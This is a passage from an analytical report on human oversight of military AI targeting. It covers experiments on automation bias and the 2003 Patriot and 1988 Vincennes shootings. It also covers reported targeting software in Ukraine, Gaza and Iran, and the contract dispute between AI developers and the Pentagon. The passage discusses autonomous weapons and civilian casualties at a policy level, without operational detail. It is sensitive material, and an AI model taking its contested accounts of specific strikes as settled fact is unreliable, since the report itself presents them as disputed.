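Some vehicles in a swarm will also be out of contact. In the DARPA exercise, vehicles lost contact whenever they had no line of sight to the base station. If each of 100 vehicles is out of contact 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, an average of five are out of contact at any moment, and an abort command has a 0.6 per cent chance of reaching all 100 at once.

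Armies short of people are moving in this direction anyway. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that a Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, has one pilot run a raid by five bomber drones. Five is also the number in the worked example, but here the timing of the attacks matters more than the formula. If the pilot needs three minutes for each attack, drones arriving three minutes apart each get the pilot's full attention, but if all five arrive together, the last has to wait 12 minutes or attack without the pilot.

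A limit on the number of drones per operator would treat these two raids alike. A better rule would limit how many engagements can await one person's decision at once and make the remaining weapons hold until that person is free.

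## Evidence on how far people check or defer to machines

An operator who has enough time and a clear screen may still approve whatever the machine recommends. People usually call this automation bias, but *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines the term more carefully, as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability justifies. By that definition, someone who follows a reliable aid and is occasionally wrong as a result is not biased. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting sound advice in favour of one's own judgement.

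Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is in a given situation. With the vehicle recogniser in the earlier worked example, a calibrated operator would accept most alarms where half the vehicles were military and doubt most of them on the mostly civilian road. An operator with the same level of trust in both places would trust the machine too much or too little in one of them.

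Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a tractor that the software mislabels as a tank. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, an operator might overlook children beside a real tank because the software flags only vehicles. Nearly all experiments on military tasks measure errors of commission.

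### Civilians, cadets and a random adviser

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, published in 2024, had 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, identify aircraft. Each participant saw an aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. A supposed team member, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep or change theirs. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

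Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Describing the adviser as well tested raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points.

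These figures include people who corrected a wrong answer on good advice, so they do not measure automation bias directly. The participants also had good reason to take advice, because they were hardly better than chance at telling the aircraft apart. In five practice rounds without time pressure, they got 2.65 right on average, compared with 2.5 expected by chance.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. When the algorithm's advice was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of switching to it, compared with 18.2 per cent for the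 civilians.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. Other explanations are possible. The civilians took part in 2022, before chatbots became common, and lived in nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. However, background in AI had no detectable effect of its own in this comparison, which counts against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets.

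The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds it counted. That figure is hard to use because the count seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to reject. There were 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions had an algorithm, so one would expect about 524 rounds with an algorithm's advice, and the study counts 516.

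Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found far more deference in the experiments described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, then had them fly a simulated drone mission. Eight images appeared in turn for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

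| | 135 participants at a university | 423 participants online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Choices about firing that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9 per cent of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed, and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box.

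Participants still used some judgement. They changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, and were less willing to change an answer when they had judged the people in the image to be civilians. In the university experiment, those who changed their answers had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

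It is less clear that deferring was unreasonable. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and it then disagreed with half of their answers. A participant who knew they were right 72 per cent of the time could infer that the robot was right only half the time, provided its errors were independent of theirs. But a participant who was guessing would see the same rate of disagreement even with a perfect robot. Nobody told the participants how well they were doing, so the unsure ones had little way of noticing that the robot was useless. Operators who rarely learn what they hit have much the same difficulty judging a machine's advice.

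### Fatigue, habit and language models

Tired people may be worse at judging their own mistakes. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* is about operators who search for undersea threats with software that marks possible targets. It reports that the markings did not improve detection at times of day when participants were alert. Detection with the markings held up under fatigue, but tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. If operators ask for a second opinion only when they feel unsure, they may be less likely to have these errors checked.

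Working with a machine can also change how people judge without it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and carried the bias over to ambiguous cases. Someone who has used the same recogniser for months may therefore no longer be an independent check on it.

People seem more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military dilemmas, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often doubted that the robot understood morality, and none described following it blindly. These are participants' own accounts of their reasons, so they may miss some of the robot's influence. Still, it is plausible that operators defer to software on whether an object is a tank and resist it on whether to fire, although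 identifying the object often settles the decision to fire.

Research on serving officers has mostly measured attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey experiment on trust in AI for strategic decisions among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reported that service members' trust depends on a machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. Stated trust is a poor guide to whether people check a machine's advice. The West Point cadets scored slightly higher than the civilians on trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet followed wrong advice less than half as often.

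Published trials of language-model advisers with serving personnel seem to be lacking, though there is more work on the models themselves. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording or rerunning a crisis simulation changed the models' decisions. Officers could check for this by asking twice and distrusting advice that changes, but less careful ones could keep asking until they get the answer they want.

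Language models also give reasons for their advice. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* points out that a fluent explanation may make advice more credible even when the reasoning behind it is weak. The advisers in the aircraft and drone experiments gave no explanations, so those results may understate how persuasive a language model would be.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

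On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, according to FlightGlobal.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry into the first shooting. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because of its flight profile and because it did not answer an electronic "friend or foe" signal. The programmed criteria were very broad and covered missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. A fault in the aircraft's transponder also contributed, most likely a power failure that the cockpit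 did not show to the pilot and navigator.

The battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, longer than the 10-second veto that Puscas reports for the Patriot. They followed their rules and fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Patriot training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not concentrate on recognising false alarms, so this crew was unlikely to wait. The crew also had little to check the symbol against. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery lacked the wider picture of the airspace, and nobody had loaded the codes for a second friend-or-foe mode that all coalition aircraft used.

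US Central Command's conclusion was narrower. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its officials said the transponder failure had led the Patriot to misidentify the aircraft. This is true but incomplete, because a broken transponder is a foreseeable fault, and the RAF inquiry's longer list explains why neither the software nor the crew caught it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance across the whole war and found that the encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The crews wrongly shot down two aircraft, which is very few for 41,000 flights but almost a fifth of the 11 targets.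 The board recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require changes to software and displays as well as training.

Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation. The crew trusted the software too much, but even a sceptical crew in the same battery would have had hardly any evidence to justify overruling it.

### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all of the about 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), in which the American military examined its own conduct, found nobody culpable. But it compared the crew's testimony with the ship's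 data recordings, which contradicted the crew on the most important points.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, collected accurate data, which showed the airliner climbing steadily and sending only a friend-or-foe reply of a kind that both civilian and military aircraft use. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, so people had to judge that.

The first mistake came from an operator and an awkward control. When the airliner took off, the operator pointed the friend-or-foe equipment at the airport area and left it there for almost 90 seconds. The equipment did not follow the selected aircraft automatically, so it probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator thought the reply came from the airliner and announced that it was an F-14 fighter.

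Another crew member then reported repeatedly that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that under stress he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him, and said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them."

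The captain was busy with the gunboats and learned of the aircraft less than four minutes before deciding to fire. The large screens he used could not show altitude, so he would have had to check a small readout to discover the error. The inquiry recommended equipment that follows the selected aircraft and an option to show altitude on the large screens.

The reviewing commanders disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. The head of Central Command thought the last report might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted this because the captain still faced an unidentified aircraft that was closing on his ship and ignoring warnings.

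Writers on automation have used the case to support opposite claims. Puscas attributes it partly to excessive trust in the combat system. Kahn and colleagues present it as algorithm aversion, writing that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of a civilian airliner. Neither account fits the inquiry's findings well. Aegis made no such identification, and according to the inquiry, the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. He and his adviser put too much trust in what other people told them.

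### How little a reviewer may add

Suppose a machine is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. (The numbers in this example are illustrative.) A reviewer who catches half of those errors leaves 50, or 5 per cent of all cases. A reviewer who usually defers and catches only a fifth leaves 80, or 8 per cent. Reviewers also overrule the machine when it is right, and those errors have to be added:

| Reviewer | Machine errors that remain | Right answers wrongly overruled | Total errors in 1,000 cases |
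| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Careful: catches half, overrules 1% of right answers | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| Deferring: catches a fifth, overrules 1% | 80 | 9 | 89 |
| Distrustful: catches half, overrules 6% | 50 | 54 | 104 |

If the machine errs in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrules a share *w* of its right answers, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. The reviewer reduces total errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, which gets harder as machines improve. If a machine errs in only 10 of 1,000 cases, a careful reviewer who catches half of its errors and wrongly overrules about 1% of its right answers removes 5 errors but adds about 10.

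The total gives all errors equal weight, which is wrong for a weapon. If the reviewer can only approve or reject strikes that the machine proposes, each uncorrected machine error is a wrongful strike, and each correct answer that the reviewer overrules is a missed target. The distrustful reviewer then halves the wrongful strikes but causes 54 missed targets, which many people would accept if the weapon were used over a town. If the reviewer can also order strikes that the machine did not propose, wrongly overruling the machine can kill people.

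Adding a second reviewer helps only if that person checks separately. If two people each independently catch half of 100 errors, 25 remain. If the second accepts the first's judgment without checking, as the air-threat adviser on the USS Vincennes did, 50 remain.

Real reviewers may also catch fewer errors than experiments suggest. When experimenters insert wrong advice at random, it will often accompany a clear picture, in which a person can see the mistake. Real software is more likely to err on pictures that show smoke, an odd angle or a tractor under a net, and these may fool the person too.

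### What trials say about the remedies

Training is the remedy governments mention most readily. The West Point results are encouraging, but to show that training caused the difference, researchers would have to train only some members of a single group. Training can also teach deference, as in the Patriot case. The inquiry into the Vincennes shooting suggested live missile exercises in which some incoming drones fly like airliners. This seems more useful than a general warning about automation bias, because it gives crews practice in recognising when to hold fire.

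The evidence that explanations help is weaker. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that found the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Medicine offers some direct evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found ten that described over-reliance or related biases. Two studies found that reliance did not change despite added explanations or better integration of the software into clinicians' work. These are only two studies, but they do not support the hope that on-screen explanations will make operators check the output.

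Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing people to think first reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. They suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only on request, but did not test either for decisions to kill. Their own results give some reason for doubt, because every participant had to commit to an answer before hearing the robot, and most answers still changed when it disagreed. There was no comparison group that heard the robot first, so it is unclear whether committing to an answer helped a little or not at all.

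A delay after the recommendation lets more data arrive, which would probably have saved the Tornado even if the crew had learned nothing new themselves. It does not help if the threat arrives before the data.

The experiments provide only limited evidence about the effect of showing operators a machine's uncertainty. The cadets followed advice nearly twice as often when the adviser was "well tested" as when it was still in testing, while the young civilians made virtually no distinction. Some people evidently use information about reliability and others ignore it. But the experimenters had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the cadets who relied on the labels gained nothing. Information about reliability helps an operator only if somebody has measured that reliability under the right conditions. The labels also described the adviser in general, so the experiments did not directly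 test the effect of a confidence score for each target. The research on interfaces that Puscas cites is better evidence on that question.

### From students and online samples to combat

Most of this evidence comes from people with no military experience and from simulated AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that about a third of the studies it reviewed simulated the AI, and it warns that online workers give only a general idea of how people make decisions with AI. It recommends measuring reliance among the people who do the job.

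Deference could be worse in combat than in these experiments. The experimental advice was wrong about half the time, while a fielded system should be right far more often. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, people make significantly more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Combat is also far more stressful than a survey, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that even their task was not particularly stressful.

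Other differences suggest less deference. Trained specialists should recognise aircraft much better than the general public did, and people who are sure of their own answer defer less. Seeing a system fail may also make users too distrustful. The healthcare review describes clinicians whose trust fell sharply after they saw errors, even though the system was performing within its expected limits.

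The experiments also leave out the organisation around the operator. Participants answer alone and can ignore the machine without penalty, whereas a Patriot crew had rules of engagement, a firing doctrine and good reason to fear for their lives. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures that call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants can lead to harm even if no individual soldier shows automation bias.

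Unsure people often give up a correct judgement when a machine contradicts it. This pattern probably carries over to targeting decisions, but the percentages do not. A defence ministry could not cite the cadets' 8.3 per cent as the rate at which its officers will accept bad targeting advice. Even for cadets looking at pictures of aircraft, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

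## How people and machines have shared targeting in recent wars

Most public information about targeting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran comes from governments defending their own conduct, companies that sell drones, and officers who spoke anonymously. Video and wreckage can show which weapon hit a building, but seldom who chose the building. The witnesses describe four different ways of dividing the work:

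| Case | Who or what nominates the target | Who checks, and for how long | Who releases the weapon | What the machine does alone | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine, guided final approach | A drone operator | The same operator, time not public | The operator | Follows the chosen image and steers into it | Official statements, video |
| Ukraine, reported test in 2024 | The drones | Nobody | Whoever launched them | Searches, selects and strikes | One named witness |
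| Gaza, Lavender | Software | An officer, about 20 seconds | Officers authorise the bombing | Marks suspects | Anonymous insiders, whom the military contradicts |
| Iran, US strikes | Analysts and the Maven software | Analysts, lawyers and a senior commander, time not public | US forces on a commander's order | Labels objects, ranks targets, proposes weapons | Official statements, anonymous officials |

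### Ukraine

Ukraine's small attack drones have become more autonomous mainly because of jamming. A pilot steers by the drone's camera, and the drone can fly off course if the enemy jams the radio near the target. With newer software, the operator picks a target on the screen, and the drone tracks it and steers into it even if the link fails. Janes describes this arrangement in its report on a briefing by Nataliia Kushnerska, head of the Ukrainian defence technology cluster Brave1. The defence ministry has also described a switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). Trench Art dates large-scale use on short-range drones to 2025 and on longer-range ones to 2026.

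Videos also provide some evidence of automated attacks, but a drone flying into a truck looks much the same whether a person or a program chose the truck. Russian forces intercepted the video feed of a Ukrainian drone that kept its lock and continued the attack after losing its signal, as shown in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*. The War Zone examined two videos of supposedly automated attacks and found the claims somewhat exaggerated, since an autopilot holding its course would explain what they showed. A Ukrainian expert known as "Flash" made a similar point about videos of Russian Shahed drones, according to prm.ua. He distinguishes recognising an object, selecting it as a target and steering towards it. The operator loses the choice of target only if the drone does the selecting.

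According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which explains why the army uses the software. Target recognition now works at an average of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres. The longer range also lengthens the time in which nobody may be able to call off the attack. If a drone flies at 25 metres per second (an illustrative speed) and loses its link as soon as it locks on, it cannot be recalled for the last 12 seconds of its flight from 300 metres, or the last 40 seconds from 1 kilometre.

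Software that selects targets by itself seems to work less well. Matviyuk, from a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because of camouflage, whereas CSIS credits the software with countering camouflage and decoys. Matviyuk's statement deserves more weight than most manufacturers' claims because it doesn't help him sell the technology.

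The reported 2024 attack by ten drones near Bakhmut is the only case here in which machines selected the targets. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut their own communications link and attacked without human input into the final decision. The account originates with the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. He made the claim under his own name, which adds some credibility, but he works in the industry that would benefit from it.

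Small Wars Journal also reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. This is hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's description of AI steering drones in that stage. The official policy is probably closer to what *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* describes, which is that a human must make any decision to strike.

Drone groups blur even this rule. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* describes several drones that reached a Russian position and determined among themselves when to attack. Their maker, Swarmer, says that humans approve the strikes. In that arrangement, the software still chooses when to carry out an attack that a person has approved, and the timing can determine who is nearby.

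### Gaza

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, describes Lavender, software that marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. Officers told Abraham that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

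The army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). One officer said they usually spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The check would miss the most obvious kind of mistake, a male civilian whom the software had taken for a fighter.

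According to The Conversation, a program called Habsora, or the Gospel, identifies buildings to bomb, and another, called Where's Daddy?, alerts the military when a person whom Lavender has marked returns home, often to his family. If the accounts are right, software proposed the target and helped set the time and place of the strike, with one short human check in between.

The Israeli military denied the central claims in a response that The Guardian published in April 2024. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently verify each target under international law and the military's directives.

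Some of this disagreement is about words, because a database that ranks people by how closely they resemble known fighters could fit both descriptions. The dispute over whether officers had to make a real check is factual. Armies don't always follow their rules, and the military has described its rules while the officers described what they did.

The evidence against the military comes from six intelligence officers who, according to Common Dreams, had first-hand involvement. Their accounts are better evidence than rumour, but the officers are anonymous, and outsiders cannot tell how typical their units were. The many later articles mostly retell the same six interviews, so they add little independent confirmation. Abraham also identified the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 as the pseudonymous author of a 2021 book about AI-powered warfare. This makes it more plausible that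 the army wanted such a system, but it does not show how carefully officers used it.

### Iran

American officials have been more open about the software they used in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines satellite images, drone video, radar signals and other data on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that image-recognition software marks possible targets with a yellow box. A user can select a target, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen.

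People familiar with the planning told the Washington Post, in *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), that Maven suggested targets before the war, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A former senior defence official said that legal advisers review nominated targets and that a three-star commander usually approves them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command and the only one of these sources to speak on the record, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". None of them said how long people spent on each target.

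American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or about one every 86 seconds. Each review could have taken longer than that, because many teams worked in parallel and analysts had spent years preparing target lists. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 342 a day.

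The time available to check each target depends on how many people do the checking. CSIS quotes an assessment of an earlier exercise in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. For illustration, if everyone worked a ten-hour day and each cell had to handle 342 targets that day, the large cell would have about 58 hours of staff time for each target and the small one 35 minutes. Much of the time saved had gone on gathering data, which the software does well. But with fewer people looking at each target, there are fewer chances for someone to notice that a building has changed.

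On the first day of the war, a missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said that at least 175 people died, most of them children. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the naval base beside the school. The United States is the only party to the war that uses Tomahawks, so the video is good evidence that it also struck the school. Anonymous officials told the newspaper that, according to a preliminary military inquiry, Central Command had set the coordinates using old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school as a military target. Fences had separated the school from the base since 2016 at the latest. The US government has not publicly accepted the finding. Shortly before AP (2026) reconstructed the strike in July, President Trump said that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think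 the United States was responsible.

Accounts of the software's role conflict. The officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reaches the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and unnamed sources. They thought the compound had probably long been on a target list and that, under normal practice, people would have rechecked it 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Klare calls the role of AI unclear, but also writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

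The human explanation has more support, but the software still matters. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but nobody saw the note because the military's systems were not connected. A program that compares recent satellite images might have caught the mistake, whereas one that ranks targets from an old database will pass it on. The commander who approves the result will then see precise coordinates but no indication of how old the label is.

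### Whether decision-support software belongs in the definition

Lavender and Maven apply no force, so neither is an autonomous weapon under the characterisation that the GGE agreed in September 2026. The Ukrainian drones that finish an attack alone do apply force, but they do not meet the characterisation either when an operator has determined the specific target. Only the reported 2024 test clearly meets it.

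Software that only recommends targets can still largely determine which ones are attacked. Suppose it scores 10,000 buildings and shows an officer the top 50. The officer can reject any of the 50 but never sees the other 9,950, some of which might offer a similar military advantage with less danger to civilians. If the officer also has only 20 seconds for each building and sees only the evidence the software selected, the officer's approval adds very little human judgment.

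The characterisation excludes attacks in which the people involved have themselves determined the target, and it is doubtful that an officer who glances at a name and confirms that it belongs to a man has done so. If this does not count as determining the target, others could argue that a government's recommendation software and a guided missile together are an autonomous weapon. Most states would probably resist this reading, because the officer's approval is still a human intervention.

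The best reason to review autonomous weapons and decision-support systems together is that they fail in the same ways. A recogniser trained on poor data makes the same mistakes whether it guides a munition or highlights possible targets on a screen, and people may defer to it in both cases. Separate rules would also create a loophole. An army could exempt a weapon that selects its own targets from the rules on autonomous weapons by adding a button that a tired operator presses every ten seconds, without making anyone safer. The reports of serious harm to civilians in Gaza and Iran also concern decision-support systems, so a review that excludes these systems will miss much of what already happens.

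There are also good reasons to keep decision support separate from autonomous weapons. Decision support has no obvious boundary, since it includes Maven but also maps, intelligence databases and software that translates intercepted calls. Rules written for weapons fit it badly, because limits on flight time and requirements for self-destruct mechanisms can't apply to a database. The talks work by consensus, and a wider scope would give reluctant governments more to object to. Even Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) treats autonomous weapons in Ukraine separately from "military AI more broadly" in Gaza and Iran, and calls for states to negotiate on the weapons. Governments can discuss the rest in a forum the United Nations has added on military uses of AI (Vestner and Cleobury, *AI in the Military Domain*, 2026).

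The arguments for treating targeting software separately from autonomous weapons are mostly about legal rules, and the arguments for treating them jointly are mostly about understanding how people and machines fail together. A treaty could therefore keep the narrower definition while experts still examine the software that supplies a weapon's targets. If they examined only the weapon, they could approve a munition that hits its coordinates every time and never check where the coordinates came from.

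### Limits set by AI developers

Maven also includes a general-purpose language model, a program trained on a wide range of text and not built for one military task. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, to classified networks. CSIS reports that such models let analysts ask questions in ordinary language, find patterns across thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action.

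Descriptions of Claude's role in targeting vary. The New York Times writes that it "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. According to Klare, commanders can use Maven and Claude together to generate and rank target lists. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a program that picks out points of interest influences which of them officers consider as targets. The Soufan Center (2026) notes that Claude's exact uses are not public.

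It is also harder to test than an image recogniser, which has a defined task. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent in bad conditions. Those figures are old, but they measure performance on that task. A summary of intelligence reports is harder to assess because it can leave out a mention of a school even when every sentence in it is accurate.

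Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a court opinion, reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused, and on 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, which led to an order to remove it from Pentagon systems.

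Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that today's models are too unreliable to power autonomous weapons and that proper guardrails do not exist. He did not object to such weapons in principle and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He also said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

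The government's main argument was about who decides. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Joel Thayer of the AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, said that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This worry is fair when a supplier might withdraw its software during an operation, but weaker when both sides had accepted a restriction in an earlier contract, since the Pentagon could plan around the restriction or buy from someone else.

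Justice Department lawyers also told a court that the Pentagon has to trust its AI supplier because models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that it cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If the models are that opaque, the people who test weapons and review their legality will struggle to evaluate them too, which supports Anthropic's caution about putting one in charge of a weapon.

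The courts have so far disagreed. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different law, by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so. These cases concern procurement law and the company's constitutional rights, so even a final ruling would not settle how much control people must have over a weapon.

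Anthropic's competitor OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permits all lawful purposes but forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the Pentagon's directive calls for human judgement rather than control, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) confirms that this does not necessarily require a human in the loop. The clause therefore forbids very little unless another law or policy requires human control.

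OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes, such as a revised directive, would not loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published wording does not have this effect.

OpenAI's technical limits may matter more than the clause. The company runs the model only in the cloud, with its own safety software and cleared staff, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is true of a drone that has to keep working after jamming cuts its link. A drone with a working link could in principle take its instructions from the cloud, so the protection would depend on whether OpenAI's monitoring detects the use and the company acts on it.

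Neither company's limits on autonomous weapons cover most of what language models reportedly did in the war against Iran. Amodei lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses Anthropic supports, and as of April 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon had put any leading model inside an autonomous weapon. A company's conditions also apply only to its own products. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so the military can replace a supplier whose conditions it dislikes.

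## Records, investigation and responsibility after an engagement

Suppose an army sends a loitering munition to search a valley for tanks, and it destroys a bus, killing 14 civilians. The operator was supervising four munitions in veto mode and had ten seconds to stop each strike. (The numbers are illustrative.) The first report to headquarters will probably state that the weapon raised an alarm and the operator did not veto the strike, which is accurate but explains very little.

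### What investigators need

A fuller log of the same strike might look like this:

| Seconds after the match | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The recogniser gives the bus a score of 91 out of 100 as a tank |
| 2 | A symbol and a still image reach the operator's screen |
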